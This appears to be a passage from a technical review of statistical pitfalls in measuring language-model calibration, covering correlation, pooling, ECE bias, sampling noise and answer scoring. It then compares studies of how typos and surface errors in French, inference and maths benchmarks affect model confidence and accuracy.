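*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 or a man aged 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, which runs against stereotype. The models stated their confidence in each match, and Lee correlated that confidence with correctness.

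A low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what a calibrated model would have scored. The table therefore includes the r each model would have if it were perfectly calibrated, sd(c)/√(p(1 − p)), where sd(c) is the standard deviation of the model's confidence and p is its accuracy, derived from Lee's published results.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | sd(c) | Measured r | r if calibrated | Slope |
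|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.057 | −0.143 | 0.13 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.126 | −0.015 | 0.27 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.080 | −0.207 | 0.17 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.076 | −0.273 | 0.17 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

Even perfect calibration would give correlations of only 0.13 to 0.27 here. Claude's correlation of 0.119 is more than half of what it would be if Claude were perfectly calibrated, though it looks close to useless. Dividing the measured correlation by the calibrated one gives the slope from regressing correctness on confidence, which is 1 for a calibrated model however much its confidence varies.

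But a narrow range can't explain the negative correlations of Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. With 396 independent answers, the 95 percent margin on r would be about ±0.10, but these answers aren't independent, because they all concern the same three texts and one wrong match forces another. DeepSeek's r of 0.015 is therefore hard to tell apart from the calibrated 0.13, though its overconfidence of 0.66 is clear without the correlation. With only three texts, a model could also get a negative r just by being surest about the one it usually gets wrong.

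Perturbation can also change the range of a model's confidences. If typos spread them out, r can rise even though calibration hasn't improved. A tester should report the standard deviation of confidence and the slope along with r, and should not compare values of r between conditions with different spreads.

### Too few points

In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked four models to solve 100 maths word problems and state their confidence. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bins and correlated mean confidence with accuracy across the bins.

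| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | r over bins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 99.8% | 0.072 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 56% | 99.6% | 0.436 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 43% | 94.7% | 0.517 | 1.0 | 0.0072 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 99.8% | 0.748 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 is by far the best calibrated model but has the worst possible correlation, −1. GPT-3.5 has a perfect correlation of 1, although it was almost certain of every answer and got three quarters of them wrong. Nearly all the stated confidences were between 90 and 100 percent, so most bins were empty. Two filled bins would produce a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 with a p-value of 1.0, and Groot and Valdenegro-Toro attribute the high p-values to the small number of filled bins. LLaMA-2's p-value would fit three filled bins. Its perfect correlation is "significant", yet the model is overconfident by 52 points.

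A correlation computed from three points is not much more informative than one computed from two. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would give an r beyond ±0.9 about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for five points and less than 0.1 percent for ten.

Perturbation tests are prone to this problem because a clean, a mild and a strong version of the input give only three data points. The remedy is to use several kinds of perturbation at several strengths and to state the number of points. With only two or three conditions, it is better to leave out the correlation and report how much confidence and accuracy each changed.

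### Pooling answers from different conditions

Testers often put the answers from all conditions into one pile and compute a single correlation. The covariance in that correlation has two parts. If condition k supplies a share w_k of the answers, with mean confidence C_k and accuracy A_k, then

cov(c, a) = Σ_k w_k cov_k(c, a) + Σ_k w_k (C_k − C̄)(A_k − Ā)

The first sum measures whether confidence separates correct from wrong answers within a condition. The second measures whether mean confidence follows accuracy from one condition to another. They can have opposite signs, as in these 200 invented answers:

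| Condition | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 50 | 40 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 50 | 50 |
| Misspelled | 0.55 | 50 | 20 |
| Misspelled | 0.45 | 50 | 30 |

Mean confidence equals accuracy in both conditions, at 0.90 on clean text and 0.50 on misspelled text. The between-condition part of the covariance between confidence and correctness is therefore 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040. Within each condition, however, the more confident answers are wrong more often, so the within-condition part is −0.005. The total is 0.035, and the pooled r is +0.37, although r is −0.33 on clean text and −0.20 on misspelled text. This model's confidence is useful for deciding whether to trust misspelled inputs less, but checking the misspelled answers with the lowest confidence would find fewer errors than checking answers at random.

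AUROC splits in a similar way. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the invented case, λ is 0.40. The confidences rank 90 percent of the pairs from different conditions correctly, but only 35 percent of those from the same condition. The pooled AUROC is 0.68, which sounds respectable.

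Bulut groups the attempts by maths problem, with several attempts at each. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the problem's difficulty, and on nothing from the attempt itself, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of an attempt. Using the first four tokens, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

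Confidence computed from token probabilities shows a milder version of this. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four such measures on five reasoning models answering maths and science questions. In every combination, the measure was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

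Pooling can even reverse the order that two methods have on every separate part of the data, which is why *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROCs only for completeness. The remedy is to compute r and AUROC within each condition and to report the relationship between conditions separately.

### Scores that ignore the answer

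The simulation by Xia and colleagues, in which a score based only on difficulty did well, is an extreme case of pooling. Each question gets a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of its ten answers is correct with probability 1 − d. The simulation compares four ways of assigning confidence, and the last column below follows from the definitions of those four ways.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AUROC within a question |
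|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 − d for every answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The 0.83 needs no simulation. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones mostly from hard questions. With confidence c = 1 − d, the correct answers have density 2c, and a share 2c − c² of the wrong answers lies below c. The chance that a random correct answer has the higher confidence is therefore

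∫₀¹ 2c (2c − c²) dc = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Even the third score, which is a coin toss weighted by difficulty, gets an AUROC of 0.67.

A score that doesn't depend on the model's answer seems useful in some cases, although Xia and colleagues call it uninformative in practice. If a model answers each question once, a difficulty score can help decide which questions to pass to a person. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response, which mostly reflects difficulty, to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this method generated 82 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7 to 79.5 percent.

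A difficulty score can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, and it won't change when a typo switches the model's answer from Mercury to Venus if the question looks as easy as before. It gets 0 on Xia and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which checks whether answers with different meanings get different confidences. A simpler safeguard is to report a baseline that uses only the question. If the model's confidence predicts correctness no better than this baseline, it adds nothing about the particular answer.

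### Noise in accuracy

Suppose a model answers 375 of 500 clean questions correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019

or 1.9 points. That is more than the largest accuracy loss of 1.79 points that Yu and colleagues found for strong perturbations of French questions.

Now suppose that with typos the model loses 18 answers that it had right and gains 10 that it had wrong, so accuracy falls from 75.0 to 73.4 percent. If the two conditions used different questions, the standard error of the 1.6-point drop would be 2.8 points. With the same questions in both, the 472 whose outcome didn't change drop out of the comparison. Let b and g be the shares of answers lost and gained:

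SE = √[(b + g − (b − g)²) / n] = √[(0.036 + 0.020 − 0.016²) / 500] = 0.0106

The standard error falls to 1.1 points. The tester would need nearly seven times as many questions to get the same precision without pairing. But the 95 percent interval for the drop still runs from −0.5 to 3.7 points, so the tester can't conclude from this test that typos did any harm. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop this size would require about 1,700 paired questions, or about 12,000 per condition without pairing.

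This noise also affects the slope. If mean confidence fell by 0.8 points in the same test, the slope would be 2, which suggests that confidence moved half as much as it should. But dividing the interval for accuracy by 0.8 gives slopes from −0.6 to 4.6, even with the change in confidence treated as exact.

Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the z-score of a paired difference from 1.7, with one prediction per question, to 3.5.

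The bootstrap is the easiest way to get an interval for the slope, the correlation or ECE. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The tester must keep all versions of a drawn question together, because the clean and misspelled versions are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

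Someone who tests five paraphrases of each of 500 questions might treat the 2,500 answers as independent and report a standard error of 0.9 points. If correctness correlates at 0.9 between paraphrases of the same question, the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 543 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.9 points.

When many models and data sets are tested, some differences will look significant by chance. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examined the effects of storing small models' numbers with fewer bits. Of 80 changes in ECE, 11 had 95 percent intervals that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance alone. Six of the 11 were improvements, so reporting only the five losses could have made it look as though using fewer bits damages calibration.

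A change can be real even when it is not statistically significant, so Abbas and colleagues also tested whether each of the 80 changes was reliably smaller than 0.02. They found that 48 were.

Their study found that padding can change a compressed model's answers. Padding adds empty tokens to a question so that software can process questions of different lengths together. It changed 2.2 to 5.6 percent of the answers in a common 8-bit format, and at most 0.4 percent at 16 bits. Misspelled words often split into more tokens, so the clean and misspelled versions of a question may get different padding. In a typo test on a compressed model, some answers could therefore change because of the padding alone.

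Noise can also create a correlation when the same labels enter both variables. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a difference in accuracy between two subjects predicts how well a calibration correction carries over from one to the other. The correlation was 0.44 when both quantities used the same labelled answers, but 0.25, with an interval that included zero, when they used separate ones. The same problem arises when a tester plots the mean gap against accuracy, because the gap is calculated from accuracy. A condition whose accuracy is low by chance also gets a larger gap. Measuring the two on separate halves of the questions avoids this.

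### Why ECE is too high in small samples

ECE is biased upwards for a model that is perfectly calibrated. In a bin of 20 answers with confidence 0.9, a calibrated model should get 18 right, but by chance it will often get 17 or 19. Over many bins these errors would cancel, except that ECE takes their absolute values and so counts each one as miscalibration. For a bin with m answers and true accuracy p, the expected absolute error is approximately

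√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p) / m) ≈ 0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / m)

The next table applies this to a perfectly calibrated model, whose true calibration error is zero. Its answers fall into ten bins with the same number of answers in each. In each column, all its confidences are close to the accuracy shown at the top.

| Answers | Expected ECE, accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.75 | Accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
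| 500 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.028 |

The bias grows as accuracy approaches one half, because p(1 − p) is largest there. If typos lowered accuracy from 0.9 to 0.75 on 200 questions, and the model lowered its confidence by exactly the right amount, its expected ECE would still rise from 0.054 to 0.077. Equal-width bins can increase the bias further, because most answers on clean text may fall in the top bin, where the noise averages out, while answers on perturbed text spread over several bins with few answers each.

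In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used the confidences of image classifiers to simulate models with a known true calibration error, then measured the bias in ECE. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least trustworthy when calibration is good. Putting an equal number of answers in each bin reduced the bias, as did starting with two bins and adding more for as long as accuracy rose from each bin to the next.

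The bias matters less for a badly calibrated model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from one data set and found that DeepSeek-8B's average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500. But with 50 questions, ECE varied between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.038.

ECE can also jump when a tiny change in confidence moves answers across a bin boundary. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct, so its ECE is 0. If confidence then rises to 0.501 on the correct answers and falls to 0.499 on the wrong ones, ECE depends on the number of bins. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the correct answers from the wrong ones and raises ECE to 0.499. With eleven, all the answers share a bin and ECE stays at 0. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes this oscillation between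 odd and even numbers of bins.

A tester can find out how much of an ECE is upward bias by keeping the model's confidences and drawing new outcomes at random, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of counting as correct. The average ECE over many draws is what perfect calibration would give on that test. Comparisons between conditions should use the same number of questions and the same bins. The mean gap doesn't have this bias, because its positive and negative chance errors cancel on average.

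The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model whose confidence is always equal to its overall accuracy scores 0.16 when that accuracy is 0.8 and 0.25 when it is 0.5, so a higher Brier score after a perturbation need not mean worse calibration. When a model gets nearly everything wrong, its Brier score can also be lower even though its calibration is worse. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.42, but its Brier score in Chinese was second best among the non-English languages.

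Finally, ECE can change because the model starts picking a different option more often. The largest increase that Abbas and colleagues measured was 0.154, for a tiny model answering yes-or-no questions. The model barely distinguished yes from no before or after compression, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55. But its share of "yes" answers fell from 58 to 19 percent, although "yes" was correct for 62 percent of the questions. After they corrected that shift with a single constant, the change in ECE was −0.031. Counting how often the model picks each option in each condition would reveal such a shift.

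### Scoring rules and unreadable answers

All these statistics assume that the software has read the answer and the confidence correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee show in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) that this assumption can fail badly. They ran five small open models on five data sets with five versions of each prompt.

One version of the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with the answer on the last line, but the scoring program expected the answer letter at the very start. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a response that began with "The" or "Let" was usually marked wrong even if its final answer was correct. Measured accuracy was 72 to 88 percent lower than with the other prompts, and four of the five models scored below random guessing.

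Karmakar and Chatterjee then repaired the scoring in two ways without changing the models' reasoning. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 93.8 percent of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end and forcing the model to write one valid letter recovered 102.7 percent, so accuracy was slightly higher than with the other prompts.

| Average over five models | Accuracy |
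|---|---|
| Other prompts | 0.796 |
| Reasoning prompt, first character | 0.142 |
| Reasoning prompt, text search | 0.755 |
| Reasoning prompt, forced letter | 0.808 |

In a plot of confidence against accuracy, the faulty score would have made a healthy model look wildly overconfident.

The calibration score also depends on how confidence is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE once from the raw probability of the answer letter and once after rescaling the probabilities of the valid letters to sum to 1. Across 125 combinations of model, data set and prompt, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. The average difference was 0.085 for a prompt that reordered the instructions and 0.247 for one with worked examples, so the definition can also change which perturbation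 seems most harmful.

Multiple-choice results can also depend on how answers are scored. Abbas and colleagues measured how compression changed one model's accuracy on the same questions under three scoring methods. Accuracy rose 9.8 points when they scored each option's text by its average log-probability per token, rose 0.8 points when they used the sum, and fell 13.6 points when the model chose a letter from a list.

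With verbalized confidence, the software may also fail to find a number to read. On a sentiment test, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2 percent of its answers with one plain wording of the task, and for 94.2 percent with the instructions in a different order. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude answers with no readable confidence from the ECE, and drop any condition in which fewer than 80 percent are readable. Afrin and Shihab instead keep answers with no readable confidence and assign them 0.5. These made up as much as 21 percent of one model's answers, but their conclusions held whether they kept or excluded them.

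A tester can calculate how much missing confidences could change the mean. If 10 percent of the confidences are missing and the rest average 0.80, the true mean lies between 0.72 (if all the missing ones are 0) and 0.82 (if all are 1). If typos change the mean confidence by less than the width of that range, the missing confidences could account for the change.

### What a sound test reports

- The number of questions and conditions, and whether every condition used the same questions.
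- Accuracy, mean confidence and the mean gap for each condition, with the plot.
- The slope between conditions and its interval, along with r if there are enough points.
- AUROC within each condition, and the standard deviation of confidence.
- ECE with its bins and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test, plus the Brier score.
- Intervals from a bootstrap over whole questions, and the number of comparisons made.
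- The exact definition of confidence and the rule that turns text into an answer, with the raw outputs kept for rescoring.
- The share of unreadable answers and confidences in each condition, and what happened to them.
- Results for a constant confidence and for a score that sees only the question.

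## Do typos and other surface errors break calibration?

Typos in up to a tenth of the words barely change a model's calibration when it picks from listed options without writing out any reasoning. Heavier errors in maths problems can harm calibration much more. In one test, a reasoning model's accuracy fell by 27 points while its confidence probably stayed close to 95 percent. The two tests differ in the number of errors, the task and the model, but the results most likely differ because the testers measured confidence in different ways.

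### Light errors in French questions

Yu and colleagues built their French benchmark from seven existing tests, including reading comprehension, mathematics, product-review ratings and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 600 questions from each test, 200 each for missing apostrophes, missing accents and typos. Every question has a clean, a mild and a strong version, which makes 4,200 sets of three. The results below come from 3,360 of these sets.

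Each typo replaces one letter, never the first, with its neighbour on a French keyboard, and only in words of at least four letters. Even the strong version alters only about 10 percent of the words, or 5 percent for apostrophe errors. The models answer without writing any reasoning, so their confidence is the rescaled probability of an option letter immediately after the question.

The table compares the strong version with the clean one, in percentage points. The last column covers only the questions with typos and is calculated from the results for each data set.

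| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in mean confidence | Clean ECE | Change in ECE | Change in accuracy, typos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 4.7 | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | −1.3 | −1.1 | 24.0 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 16.4 | +0.4 | −2.8 |
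| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 16.4 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

Typos caused most of the harm. Each model lost only 0.4 to 0.7 points on average when apostrophes and accents were missing, so the pooled losses of 0.6 to 1.8 points understate the effect of typos.

Confidence followed accuracy closely. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 1.15 points and mean confidence by 1.05, a slope of about 1.1 points of accuracy lost per point of confidence lost. Slopes for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 1.7, but they are too noisy to rank the models. For Qwen3-8B, the 95 percent interval for the loss of accuracy is 1.05 to 2.53 points, which gives slopes from 1.0 to 2.5 even if the measured change in confidence is treated as exact.

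ECE rose in nine of twelve comparisons (six models, each at two levels of damage), but always by less than one point, and it didn't rise steadily as the damage increased. None of the changes in ECE was significant after Yu and colleagues corrected for the 48 tests they ran. Consistent with this, a temperature fitted on clean questions also worked on the damaged ones.

The Brier score got worse for all six models, and significantly so for the three Qwen3 models in the strong version. This doesn't contradict the ECE results, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

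The Gemma models were badly calibrated even on clean text, where their ECE was 16 to 24 points. This was dozens of times larger than the increase caused by surface errors. Anyone deploying one of these models would gain much more from correcting its confidence on clean text than from dealing with spelling errors.

### Which answers change

More answers change than the small average drop in accuracy suggests. In the strong version, Qwen3-8B changed 5.9 percent of its answers: 3.4 percent of all answers went from right to wrong, 1.6 percent went from wrong to right, and the rest moved from one wrong option to another.

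Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers on clean text by margin, the probability of the chosen option minus that of the runner-up. For five of the models, the quarter with the narrowest margins contained 83 to 94 percent of the answers that became wrong in the strong version. For Gemma-3-4B, it contained 63 percent.

This helps explain why calibration held up. Narrow margins usually go with low confidence. For example, an answer with a margin of 0.10 can't have a confidence above 0.55, because the top two probabilities add up to at most 1. Typos therefore mostly changed answers that already had low confidence.

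Confident errors were about as common with light typos as without them. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 went from 7.7 to 8.0 percent of all answers for Qwen3-8B, and from 24.6 to 23.3 percent for Gemma-3-4B. A model could switch to a wrong answer and keep a confidence of 0.90, but light typos rarely seem to cause this.

A further check removed the misspelled words. Across all the questions, the correct option had a bigger lead with the misspelled word than with no word, so the models could still get some information from the misspelling. But on the questions that Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B answered correctly until a word was misspelled, the misspelling did more harm than removing the word. Perhaps these models mistook the misspelled word for a different one.

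Surface errors can also change how accurate a model is at the same confidence. When Qwen3-14B gave a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, its average confidence was about 46 percent on both clean and strongly damaged text, but its accuracy was 51 percent on clean text and 34 percent on damaged text. The model therefore went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident in that range, even though its overall ECE fell.

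The percentages 50.91 and 33.58 would fit inferred counts of 56 correct answers out of 110 and 45 out of 134. With those counts, the 17-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. That would be convincing for a bin chosen in advance, but Yu and colleagues picked this one as an example from dozens, and one or two large differences can appear by chance among that many bins. A bin of this size also holds only about 4 percent of the answers, so the shift adds about 0.3 points to ECE.

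### Decision models with more typos

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five open decision models on text with typos in 5, 10 and 20 percent of the longer words. The typos swapped or replaced letters but left words such as "not" and "never" unchanged. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and how urgently an emergency patient described in invented medical notes needs care.

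The e-SNLI sentence pairs are ordinary. The HANS pairs defeat the common shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the other's words. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept", but the lawyer may have been awake.

Delaunay measures calibration using the probability of the chosen option because the "confidence" field is a different number, as it is in Jev. In the four smaller models, the "confidence" field reflects how concentrated the probabilities are, so probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a value of only 0.632.

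The next table shows what typos in 20 percent of the words did to the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B. Each row covers 150 questions.

| Test | Form of question | Change in accuracy | Answers changed | Change in ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Choice of three | −10.0 | 17% | +3.0 (−2 to 9) |
| e-SNLI | Yes or no | −12.0 | 16% | +3.8 (−1 to 9) |
| HANS | Choice | −13.3 | 27% | +6.9 (−1 to 15) |
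| HANS | Yes or no | −14.0 | 29% | −1.4 (−7 to 8) |
| Emergency notes | Choice of three | −1.3 | 3% | −1.1 (−3 to 4) |
| Emergency notes | Yes or no | +0.7 | 2% | −1.8 (−5 to 2) |

Accuracy on the sentence pairs fell far more than in the French test, but all six intervals for the change in ECE include zero. This is only weak evidence that calibration held, because some intervals also include increases of 9 or even 15 points. With typos in 10 percent of the words, ECE on the HANS choice questions rose by 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 10. But Delaunay reports 30 such intervals, and one or two would exclude zero by chance.

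The table doesn't give mean confidence, but we can estimate roughly how much it changed on the HANS choice questions. On clean text, the model's mean confidence was 87.6 percent and its accuracy 66.3 percent. The difference of 21.3 points equals its ECE, so the model was overconfident in every bin. If that was also true of the 150 questions in the typo test, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't have grown by more than ECE did, which was 6.9 points. Since accuracy fell by 13.3 points, mean confidence must have fallen by at least 6.4 points. So the typos did lower the model's confidence, though perhaps only half as much as they should have.

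On the yes-or-no HANS questions, accuracy fell by 14 points but ECE didn't rise. Delaunay attributes this to typos breaking the exact word matches that the shortcut relies on. Without those matches, the model has less basis for confident wrong answers.

Larger models changed fewer answers when the input contained typos. With typos in 20 percent of the words, Tev1-0.8B changed 17 percent of its answers to the e-SNLI choice questions. Tev1-4B and the 9-billion-parameter Clef-Flash each changed 8.3 percent, and Nimble, which is similar in size to Clef-Flash, changed 5 percent.

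The smallest model was more poorly calibrated on difficult clean questions than on ordinary questions with typos. Its ECE was 3.7 points on clean e-SNLI pairs and 21.3 on clean HANS pairs, a difference of almost 18 points, while heavy typos added 3 points on e-SNLI. Delaunay concludes that the shortcut does more harm than surface errors at every model size, but the evidence for the larger models is weaker. Tev1-4B had an ECE of 2.9 on e-SNLI and 3.0 on HANS, so the shortcut doesn't seem to have hurt its calibration.

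Changes that leave the text intact can lower accuracy as much as typos do. When Delaunay combined the e-SNLI choice question and the yes-or-no question in one request, Tev1-0.8B changed 12 percent of its yes-or-no answers, and its accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 92.0 to 82.7 percent. This drop is between the drops caused by typos in 10 percent and in 20 percent of the words.

### Heavy errors in maths problems

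In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure when they added typos to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They made one edit to each of 30 percent of the words in a problem, leaving numbers alone. Depending on the problem, the edit deleted a letter, swapped two letters, inserted a character or substituted one. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its final answer.

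| | Clean | 30% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| ECE | 9.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest possible mean confidence | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| Lowest possible mean confidence | 76.0 | 23.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. They don't report mean confidence, but ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives an upper limit. That limit is 85.7 + 9.7 = 95.4 percent on clean text and 59.1 + 35.8 = 94.9 percent on damaged text.

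If the model was overconfident in every bin in both conditions, these limits are the actual values, and confidence fell by half a point while accuracy fell by 27, a slope of about 53. Overconfidence in every bin is the most natural reading, but the two ECE values don't prove it. If the model was underconfident in some bins, its mean confidence was below the limit and could have fallen by much more than half a point.

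The mean confidence in each condition would settle the question, and it takes one line of code to compute. A reliability diagram for each condition, with the number of answers in every bin, would also settle it.

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) report means that seem to fit the pattern Zhang and colleagues describe. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When they swapped neighbouring characters in 400 GSM8K problems, the accuracy of LLaDA-8B fell from 56.0 to 37.3 percent, but its mean confidence fell only from 98.8 to 98.2 percent. Its ECE rose from 42.8 to 61.0 points, which matches the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in both conditions to within rounding. The slope is about 31 points of accuracy lost per point of confidence lost.

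Confidence also became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.575, and on the damaged text the average confidence of correct answers was only 0.2 points higher than that of wrong ones.

The model's activations contain information about the damage. Yadav and colleagues trained a small classifier on them, and it distinguished clean problems from damaged ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.986. But that information had almost no effect on the model's confidence.

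Some of the lost accuracy may come from swaps that changed the correct answer, though, for example by turning 12 into 21. The swaps changed at least one number in 54 percent of the problems. These cases don't explain the poor ranking, because AUROC was only 0.550 on the problems with intact numbers. The size of the accuracy loss is less certain. A second language model judged that 28 percent of the damaged problems had kept their meaning, and LLaDA solved only 33 percent of those. But these judgments often disagreed with the simple check for intact numbers.

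Yadav and colleagues also tried real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, changing 16 percent of the words and none of the numbers. LLaDA solved 76.5 percent of these problems, about 20 percentage points more than on clean text. Misspellings can't plausibly make maths easier, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, which makes comparing their accuracies unreliable.

The swaps also varied in severity, from 0.05 to 0.30. The results above are for a severity of 0.15, which is comparable to changing 15 percent of the words.

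| Severity | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of LLaDA's confidence | 0.666 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.671 |

Accuracy fell steadily as severity rose, but AUROC recovered at the highest level. Each value has a margin of error of roughly ±0.06, so the dip in the middle may be partly noise. Because the sweep measures only ranking, and not ECE or mean confidence at each level, it can't show how severe the perturbation must be before calibration breaks.

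### Why the results differ

The French test and the DeepSeek test give almost opposite answers, with the other two somewhere in between.

| Model and test | Words changed | Where confidence comes from | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, French questions | 5–10% | Option letter, no reasoning | −1.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Tev1-0.8B, HANS choice | 20% | Option probability, no reasoning | −13.3 | +6.9 | −6.4 or more (inferred) |
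| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | About 15% | Tokens of the answer | −18.7 | +18.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 30% | Final answer after reasoning | −26.6 | +26.1 | Probably about −0.5 |

Model size can't explain why ECE rose by only 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B but 26.1 for DeepSeek-7B, because the two models are nearly the same size. Larger models are better calibrated within each study, but the differences are too small to account for that gap. On damaged competition problems from AIME, a much harder set, Zhang and colleagues found an ECE of 47 points for the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, 46 for the one with 14 billion and 42 for the one with 32 billion.

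Noise strength explains part of the difference in accuracy. In the French test, typos lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average when they affected 5 percent of words and by 2.4 points at 10 percent. If the loss kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 7 points at 30 percent, well short of 27. But the loss may grow faster once several words in a sentence are damaged.

Calibration depends on the kind of edit as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues report the ECE of the uncorrected confidence for each kind, with 30 percent of the words changed in every case.

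| Edit | ECE on GSM8K | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 14.9 | "rusn" for "runs" |
| Delete a letter | 18.1 | "dcides" for "decides" |
| Insert a character | 49.0 | "+sprint" for "sprint" |
| Substitute a character | 55.7 | "s9rint" for "sprint" |

Insertions and substitutions can add digits and symbols, which people rarely type in the middle of a word and which might look like part of the calculation in a maths problem. Swaps and deletions are closer to ordinary typos. If these figures come from the same DeepSeek model, whose ECE on clean text was 9.7, swaps and deletions in 30 percent of the words raised ECE by only about 5 to 8 points. Much of the headline result would then come from inserted or substituted characters that few users would type.

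Still, noise can lower accuracy without harming calibration, as long as confidence falls to match. The strength of the noise can explain why DeepSeek made so many more errors, but not why its confidence didn't fall to match them.

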